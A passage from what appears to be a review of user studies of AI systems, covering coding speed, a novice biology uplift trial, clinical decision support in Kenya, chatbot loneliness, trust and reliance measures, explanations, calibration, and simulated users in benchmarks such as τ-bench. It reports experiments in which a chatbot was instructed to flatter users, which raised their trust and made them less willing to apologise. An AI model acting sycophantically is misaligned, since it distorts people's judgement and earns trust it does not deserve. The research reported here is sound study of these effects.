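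The result also depends on the setting. The programmers knew their projects well, and the projects had strict quality standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI sped up work on a small, self-contained task, building a simple web server, by 56%. They also had preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution to tasks in the programmers' projects, but left out tests or documentation that the projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether the core works would not measure the time a programmer spends adding what is missing.

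The 19% figure is from early 2025 and doesn't measure the effect of current tools. METR's later experiment doesn't give a reliable updated figure, because some programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Models already outperform experts on some written tests of biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google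 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

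The result leaves open whether AI helped, hurt or made no difference. The interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. It includes even the large effect the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a ratio of about 2.1. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

A null result is evidence against an effect only when its interval estimate excludes effects big enough to matter. The Oxford trial's result on the level of care comes close to this standard, because it is compatible with at most a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues' main result does not come close, because so few people finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

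Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). But leaving out the others weakens the protection that randomisation gives against bias, because the people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

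The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the ratio of success rates was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The most plausible reading is that the AI helped modestly, but the trial did not establish this.

Participants' opinions of AI changed unexpectedly between the second and eighth weeks. People with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video is better than a written answer at showing someone how to handle a pipette.

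The difficulty of the task limits what any such trial can detect. Most of the control group in Romero-Severson and colleagues' trial finished the task, which left little room for improvement, so they recommend a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the core sequence was so difficult that hardly anyone finished it with or without AI. Both teams suggest recording progress through each step, which lets researchers compare the groups even when most participants finish or hardly any do.

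### Clinicians in Kenya

A system may be more useful to people who can judge its suggestions. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic patient records. The tool uses a language model to check the clinician's work at important points in a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Clinicians remain responsible for every decision, and patients never see the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI of 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

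A later trial made patients' health the main outcome. According to ReachMD, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. If they had randomised patients instead, a clinician who learned something from the AI with one patient might have applied it to another who was assigned to care without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial covered more than 9,600 patients.

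Michigan Public (2026) reports that six Kenyan family physicians graded the clinicians' notes and judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The tool cost four cents per patient. The grades are good evidence that the tool improved clinicians' work, but they are based on written records. If the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care.

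Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. If the groups were about equal in size, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 more. Accounting for the fact that each clinician treated many patients would widen it. Michigan Public instead reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, also not statistically significant. A statistical adjustment for differences between the groups may explain why this figure shows a decrease rather than an increase. Both figures are compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

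Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are too rare in primary care, and that a trial would need about 139,000 people. The figure is plausible. An ordinary trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would need:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.018 × 0.982) ÷ 0.002² = 146,000 people

Preventing two failures in every thousand visits would still matter to a large health system. Until someone runs a trial large enough to detect that reduction, the case for AI Consult rests on better clinical decisions.

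### Loneliness over several weeks

Some effects on users take weeks to appear, so no score for individual answers can measure them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

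One trial on chatbots and loneliness randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text or one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial could compare these conditions but could not show whether having a chatbot makes people lonelier than having none. Participants who used it more tended to be lonelier, but they chose how much to use it, so the chatbot may have made them lonelier or loneliness may have made them use it more.

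*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses the first problem by including a group without a chatbot. Participants either talked to Replika, a popular AI companion, or played games, and the researchers checked every day that they had done so.

A control group can change how a trial's results are interpreted. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily conversation with a chatbot, but loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. The researchers attribute the control group's improvement to the repeated measurements. Without that group, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. People who talked to the chatbot were still less lonely than the control group on most days, which supports a short-term benefit. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so those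 who disliked the chatbot may be missing.

Relief after a conversation is compatible with greater loneliness among heavy users, since someone may feel better for an hour and still see less of their friends over the following month. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of use and follow people for longer.

### When standalone scores mislead

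*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies, mostly with AI that predates chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers analysed 420 papers on generative AI. To compare results from different tasks, they measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual scores vary.

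| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

An effect of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Suppose a person scores 60 on a task, the AI scores 90 and the two together score 80. That is 20 points more than the person alone but 10 fewer than the AI alone.

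The 2024 analysis found that people and AI working together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The 2026 analysis found that working with AI improved people's own performance most when the AI was stronger. These findings are compatible because a strong AI can help a weaker partner more, but the partner may also reject its correct answers and so do worse than the AI alone.

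Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product. Choosing the better performer after seeing the scores also makes the baseline slightly too high, because that performer may have been lucky. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Scores from testing a system alone tend to overstate its value when users have to supply the facts, recognise the right suggestion or carry it out. Many participants in the Oxford trial failed to supply the facts or recognise the right suggestion, and much of the difficulty in the laboratory was in carrying out instructions. In METR's experiment, the code also had to fit a project, and the programmers had more knowledge of that project than the AI had.

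The score can understate a system's value when users know things the system doesn't and can reject its mistakes. Suppose a clinician makes the wrong decision in 20 of 100 cases, and an AI working alone is wrong in 30. If the AI flags ten of the clinician's mistakes, and the clinician corrects those and dismisses the false alarms, the clinician is wrong in only ten cases.

To learn which of these situations they are in, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Most don't measure all three. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included a score for the AI alone.

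## Experiments on trust and reliance

A trial that shows people make better decisions with an AI system may not show whether they notice its mistakes. Developers need to know whether people notice them before claiming that the system is safe to trust, because someone who can't spot a mistake will trust the system just as much when it is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a two-part questionnaire covering trust in the system's performance, such as how dependable and capable it seems, and moral trust, such as how truthful and considerate it seems.

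Reliance is behaviour, so researchers have to observe what people decide. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and it depends on whether the system does a particular job well enough to deserve trust. A chatbot may be trustworthy for correcting spelling but not for recommending drug doses.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. A nurse may distrust a tool and follow its advice anyway, because overriding it means filling in a form. A patient may trust a chatbot that is usually wrong. People may also ignore a reliable system because they once saw it make a silly mistake. High trust ratings are therefore poor evidence that a system deserves trust.

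### The same score with fewer mistakes caught

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions about whether a person with a headache needs emergency care. A chatbot advises on each one and is right 80 times. The user accepts 75 of the 80 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, and rejects the other ten. Five of those ten were wrong, and rejecting them leads to the correct decision, so the user makes 80 correct decisions in total.

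The developer then adds a persuasive explanation to every answer, and the user accepts everything.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Right advice accepted | 75 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The chatbot alone scores 80 both times, and the user's score is also 80 both times. A questionnaire might even show that trust has risen. Only the user's individual decisions show that the user no longer catches the chatbot's mistakes.

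An obvious way to measure appropriate reliance is to count how often the user accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. But that gives (75 + 5) ÷ 100 = 80% before the change and (80 + 0) ÷ 100 = 80% after it. When there are only two options, this count is the same as the user's accuracy. A more useful measure is:

share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

The share of right advice accepted minus the share of wrong advice accepted is 75/80 − 15/20, or about 19 percentage points, before the change and 100% − 100% = 0 afterwards. A user who always accepts right advice and never accepts wrong advice scores 100, while one who accepts both equally often scores 0. Medical researchers use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to assess diagnostic tests. It is best to report the two shares as well, because a cautious user and a credulous one can have the same score.

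Whether accepting everything is a mistake depends on how good the advice is. Suppose the user's original acceptance rates stay the same, but the chatbot moves to harder cases and is right in only 60 of 100. The user would then make about 66 correct decisions, compared with 60 for someone who accepted everything. If the chatbot were right in 95 cases, the user would make about 90 correct decisions, and someone who accepted everything would make 95. A user who is poor at telling right advice from wrong therefore does better to accept everything a very accurate system recommends.

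The harm each mistake could do also matters. If the five mistakes the user used to catch were advice to stay at home with a haemorrhage, the explanation has made the chatbot more dangerous. Rejecting the five pieces of correct advice may have led to nothing worse than needless trips to hospital.

### Explanations and agreement

Researchers had good reason to hope that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes. For example, a doctor who sees that a tool has highlighted the wrong part of an X-ray can reject its diagnosis. Several studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared such studies, and in them the AI alone was more accurate than people working either alone or with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and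 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks and analysed the results of roughly 100 in each condition. In two tasks, participants decided whether reviews were positive. One task used 50 beer reviews and the other 50 book reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of each set. The third task used 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, and the AI was right on 65% of them. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, but in the review tasks they could not earn the largest bonuses by copying the AI.

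Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% with the recommendation and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. With highlighted words as well, they were right 88% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the highlights runs from roughly 2.5 points worse to half a point better, so a useful benefit on this task is unlikely. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

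The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, though, accuracy when the AI was wrong was 5% higher with the explanation than with confidence alone. Most people could already spot those mistakes without help. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have become wary of an AI that made obvious errors.

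Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers intended, but they were not significantly more accurate. Someone who doubts the AI's answer to a logic question still has to find the right one.

Participants still liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations adjusted to the AI's confidence found its help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the logic questions. These opinions were a poor guide to performance, as was the belief of METR's programmers that AI had made them faster.

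Bo and colleagues treat explainable AI as a warning to people who work on AI safety. Explainable AI researchers built methods assuming that transparency would help people work with AI, but user studies later found that explanations could increase over-reliance, where people follow wrong advice. Researchers rarely ran such studies, so they held the assumption for longer than they should have.

### When ratings favour the wrong design

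Some researchers ask people to predict what the AI will decide instead of having them make their own decisions. This proxy task resembles those at the human-grounded level in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. It is convenient because participants have to study the AI's explanation, whereas people can ignore it in real use.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the two kinds of task lead to the same conclusion. Participants saw 24 photographs of food, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

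Of the 183 people who completed the proxy task, 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates. Participants also trusted it slightly more (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). In the other experiment, people made the decision about fat themselves, and 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the AI that listed ingredients. A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the explanation that users liked less.

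The designer might also have been right to choose it. These are the results for the 65 people who made real decisions with explanations:

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people saw similar plates, they accepted 78% of the right advice and 37% of the wrong advice, a difference of 41 points. With the ingredient list, the difference was 29 points. Overall accuracy was about the same for both, as in the example with 100 decisions. Participants trusted the ingredient list more, although they were less able to catch mistakes with it.

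The gap in trust was small and the experiment used a single task, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments. Explanations also improved overall accuracy, from 68% to 74%. This is not clearly better than Bansal and colleagues' result, because participants knew little about the fat content of food, scored only 46% without the AI, and would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation.

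How researchers observe people can also affect the result. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people to think aloud while making the same decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task, perhaps because having to talk made them study the explanations. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice helps researchers separate reliance from agreement, since a user who accepts correct advice may have known the answer already. But it can also change how people decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made their most accurate decisions when they had to answer first.

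### Confidence that users cannot see

A system could help users catch mistakes by indicating when its answers are uncertain. The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible answers provide some of this information. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with users' confidence in the answers.

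The study had 301 participants, who each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. To see how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, imagine picking one of each at random and checking which has the higher confidence. Guessing would identify the right answer half the time. These are the results with the models' ordinary explanations:

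| Model | Using the model's confidence | Using participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 78% | 59% |

The explanations conveyed little of the information in the models' own probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. They sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated:

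calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

If a user is 90% confident in half of the answers and 60% confident in the other half, and 60% of the answers in each half are right, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. For GPT-3.5, participants' error was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. They mostly overestimated the model. The choice of questions may explain part of this, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. Someone who expected GPT-3.5 to perform as well as usual would have been overconfident on this set.

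In another experiment, the models began their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. Participants thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its wording was more confident. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, and found that participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing answers, so a trial in which people always saw matching wording would be stronger evidence.

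Participants had learned when to doubt the model but did not know enough to correct it, so their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The models are old, and newer ones may give different explanations. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. A chatbot that reported its confidence faithfully would therefore tend to overstate how likely its answers are to be correct.

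### Trusting a chatbot that agrees

Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The published version of the sycophancy research, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. All the chatbots used GPT-4o, but the researchers instructed half to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and half to treat them as the opposite. The flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

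Participants' trust ratings for the flattering chatbot were 8% higher for performance and 9% higher for moral qualities. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Yet neither chatbot's opinion was based on the merits of the conflict, because its instructions fixed that opinion before the participant typed anything. The two groups called their chatbots objective or fair about equally often.

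The conversations also affected how people judged their own conduct. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

In another of the experiments, 801 people read a reply to an imagined dispute. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but that belief made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced them. A warning label may therefore lower people's stated trust in a source without reducing its influence on them.

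The closest evidence about behaviour comes from messages that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined dispute. Of the participants who read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who read the flattering one. Writing such a message is much easier than apologising to a friend, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they apologised in real life.

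The experiments also had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The one-point gap could therefore mean that flattery made people more self-righteous, that disapproval made them more self-critical, or both. The gap in trust is ambiguous too, because people may have marked down the chatbot that criticised them.

### What developers can establish without users

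A critic of user studies could reasonably say that many of the qualities that make a system trustworthy don't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Developers can measure reliability by comparing a system's answers with correct ones. A system that makes 20 errors on 1,000 randomly chosen cases probably has an error rate between 1% and 3%. Developers can also test robustness by rewording questions to see whether the answers change, and security by attacking the system.

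Automatic tests are far better than a trial at finding rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10,000 cases would appear about ten times in 100,000 automatic tests, but only about once in a trial where 500 people each made 20 decisions.

User studies can also be uninformative no matter how many people take part. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data, argues that researchers should first define the decision an explanation is supposed to improve, including the available choices, the information people have and how the result is scored. They should then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with that information, and how well they could do without it, by always giving the single best answer. If 95 of 100 reviews are positive, always answering "positive" scores 95, so no explanation can add more than five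 points, and researchers can learn almost nothing about the explanation from a trial that finds no improvement.

On Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, knowing the model's confidence can't improve the score of someone who knows nothing about the subject. The model's first choice is that person's best answer even when the model is unsure, because the model assigns every other option a lower probability. Knowing its confidence would help if people could skip questions. Suppose a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and the model is 90% likely to be right on ten questions and 30% likely on another ten. Accepting every answer would earn 12 − 8 = 4 points on average, but skipping the doubtful ten would earn 9 − 1 = 8. Similarly, a patient who doubts a chatbot's advice can call a doctor.

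Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment meets Hullman's standard better than the conversations about real conflicts do. The reviews had clear correct answers, and people shown the AI's confidence scored 89%, which left room for explanations to help. The conversations show that flattery and disapproval lead to different judgements, but not which judgements were more accurate, because no one established who was in the wrong.

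Hullman points out that a perfectly rational person would gain nothing from an explanation derived only from the case and the AI's prediction, because that person could extract everything useful from the case alone. Such an explanation can help only people who overlook something, and researchers still need user studies to find out whether it does.

| Claim | Are users needed? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
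| "Its error rate is 2%" | No | Compare its answers with correct ones |
| "It gives the same answer when the question is reworded" | No | Reword the questions |
| "It resists these attacks" | No | Carry out the attacks |
| "Its stated confidence matches its accuracy" | No | Compare the two on questions with known answers |
| "People trust it" | Yes | Ask people who have used it |
| "People can tell when it is wrong" | Yes | Give people right and wrong advice, and compare how often they accept each |
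| "Its explanations improve decisions" | Yes | Randomly assign people to see the explanations or not |

An error rate applies only to the kind of input on which developers measured it. If a medical chatbot has a 2% error rate on complete case descriptions, that rate doesn't apply to messages that fail to mention that a headache came on suddenly. Developers can test the chatbot on messages that patients have already written, without recruiting anyone. But if they rely on patients to notice the remaining mistakes, they need a user study to test whether patients can notice them.

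## Simulated users compared with real ones

Few developers can recruit people every time they change a system, so many have a language model play the user instead. A simulated user can hold thousands of conversations overnight, and developers can test the next version of the system with the same simulated users.

### How a simulated user works

The model playing the user gets a goal, facts that the system under test doesn't have, a rule for when to stop, and sometimes a profile. In one retail task from *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of customer service agents, the user wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is in stock, the user would rather exchange only the thermostat. The agent isn't given that preference, and the user doesn't have access to the shop's database or rules. The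 original task also includes a short profile that describes the user as detail-oriented.

The stopping rule usually requires the model to output a fixed marker once the simulated user's goal is met. Models trained as assistants often continue the conversation instead, as Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flipping the Dialogue*.

Earlier benchmarks put everything the agent needed into one opening message. In a real shop, the agent has to ask for missing details and get permission before it changes an order. A fixed script can't supply the customer's replies, because the agent may ask different questions each time. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the information they wanted.

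### Tutoring and document writing

The most favourable evidence comes from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine assistants. In 450 of them the assistant tutored the participant on a maths problem, and in 459 it helped them write an email, a blog post or a creative piece. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 10, usually after using it for more than 20 minutes.

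GPT-4o played each participant in a new conversation, and a model judge rated the conversation. A basic simulator had little information beyond the problem or topic. In tutoring, it wrote about 90 words per message, while real participants wrote 16. Other versions also had a profile of the participant, covering traits such as message length and how they gave feedback. The best of these wrote 24 words per message.

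Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations for each task into 27 groups, such as one assistant's conversations at one difficulty level, and compared how people and simulators ranked the groups. Profiles raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing, where 1 means identical rankings. A simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

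Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge. When it rated the real participants' conversations, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in document writing. So in tutoring, simulating the participants added little disagreement beyond what came from using the judge's ratings instead of theirs.

The document-writing figure is less impressive than it looks, because a simulator can get a fairly high correlation just by ranking two weak assistants last. These two, from the Phi-3 family, account for six of the 27 groups, and people gave most of the other assistants similar ratings. A simulator that put those six groups last, as people presumably did, and ordered the other 21 at random would average a correlation of 0.52. The basic simulator's 0.55 is only slightly higher, while the 0.70 with profiles is a larger improvement.

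The profiles may also have given the simulator an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o wrote them from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce. If a participant was curt because the assistant was unhelpful, the profile could include a hint of how that conversation went. No such conversations exist for a new assistant. Dou and colleagues later reused a fixed set of profiles to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5. Checking that ranking with real people would be a harder test.

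### Shopping tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria the same retail tasks they gave simulated users. They chose 18 tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times the agent succeeded in five trial runs with a simulated user, from zero to five. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and each person did four tasks.

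The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% with simulated users, the average of the six task levels. These overall rates are close because larger errors at individual levels partly cancel out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The average error across the levels was 15.1 percentage points.

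The error on the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will fail five straight attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks were at the 0% level by bad luck. Repeating the simulation would probably have raised their scores too. Chance explains less of the 21-point gap at the 60% level, though that level contains only three tasks.

The simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

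| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulation error was 11.7 points for SAE speakers and 20.3 points for AAVE speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was almost 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE. The researchers recruited only White speakers of SAE and only Black speakers of AAVE. They adjusted for education and experience with AI, but the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between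 the groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

Changing the model that plays the user also changes the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seshadri and colleagues note that the newer model may have seen the benchmark in training. A developer who updated the simulator and the agent together could mistake the nine-point increase for an improvement in the agent.

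*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of a newer agent, GPT-5.2. In it, 451 Americans and 31 simulators worked through all 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover airline bookings as well as retail. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The transcripts suggest why. Asked for his name, postcode and order number, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't have the order number and finished in three turns. Only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. Zhou and colleagues also used a model to remove conversations in which participants had played their role badly. This was sensible quality control, but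 the true gap may be wider as a result, because some real customers are careless too.

Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the user was usually at fault. A developer who reads only simulated failures will see too few of the misunderstandings that a better agent could prevent.

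Both studies define success as matching the benchmark's answer key. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. A simulator could therefore predict the official score perfectly but predict poorly whether customers got what they wanted.

### Relying on an unfinished answer

Simulated users might do better on a simpler task with no conversation. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a study by a different Zhou, showed participants a question and the start of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...". Participants could rely on the agent's hidden answer or look up the answer themselves. They earned points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up.

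Fifty people did this for 90 questions in five subjects. When the agent sounded certain, they relied on it for 90.1% of college mathematics questions and 83.3% of law questions. In another experiment, people relied on moderately confident phrases about five percentage points more often when the agent's other answers sounded unsure than when those answers sounded certain. Testing every such variation with new participants would be expensive.

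Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated the subject experiment with language models as respondents. In their main test, a model chose between relying and looking the answer up, and they recorded the probability it gave to relying. They averaged over both orders of the options. The closest match to people came from Mistral Small. These are the averages over the five subjects:

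| Agent's wording | People who relied | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 87% | 43% |
| Moderately confident | 54% | 33% |
| Unsure | 9% | 11% |

Mistral Small's rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 combinations of subject and wording. The rank correlation was still 0.84, because wording affects reliance much more than subject does, and the model put the three kinds of wording in the right order.

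The model predicted differences between subjects badly. When the agent sounded certain, people relied on the agent 2.1 points more often in philosophy than in abstract algebra, but the model predicted a difference of 16.1 points. Its average error over all such comparisons was 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with people would give an error of about 3.5. Assuming no difference between subjects would give 4.6, so a researcher would do better with that assumption than with the model. A larger model, Qwen 72B, had an error of 19.6.

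This evidence is narrow. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the most capable commercial models might do better. Their human data consist of 15 published percentages from 50 people. The original study's published data don't include individual choices or identify which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. The estimate of 3.5 also treats all the choices as independent, although each person made many. Wang and Hu disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the manuscript.

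### Ranking, success rates and differences between groups

These results look contradictory only if a simulator has to be either good or bad. Suppose a developer tests three assistants:

| Assistant | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| B | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| C | 70% | 85% | +15 points |

The simulator ranks the three assistants in the right order, so a developer who only has to choose one will correctly choose C. But every score is too high, and a developer who releases any assistant that succeeds at least 75% of the time will release all three when none should pass. Subtracting 20 points from each score would correct only B's, because the simulator also halves the difference between A and C.

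Suppose C succeeds with 80% of younger customers and 60% of older ones, and the two groups are the same size. A simulator that behaves the same way whatever age it is told to be will give the same success rate for both groups. Even if the developer corrects that rate to the overall average of 70%, the simulation still won't show that C succeeds less often with older customers.

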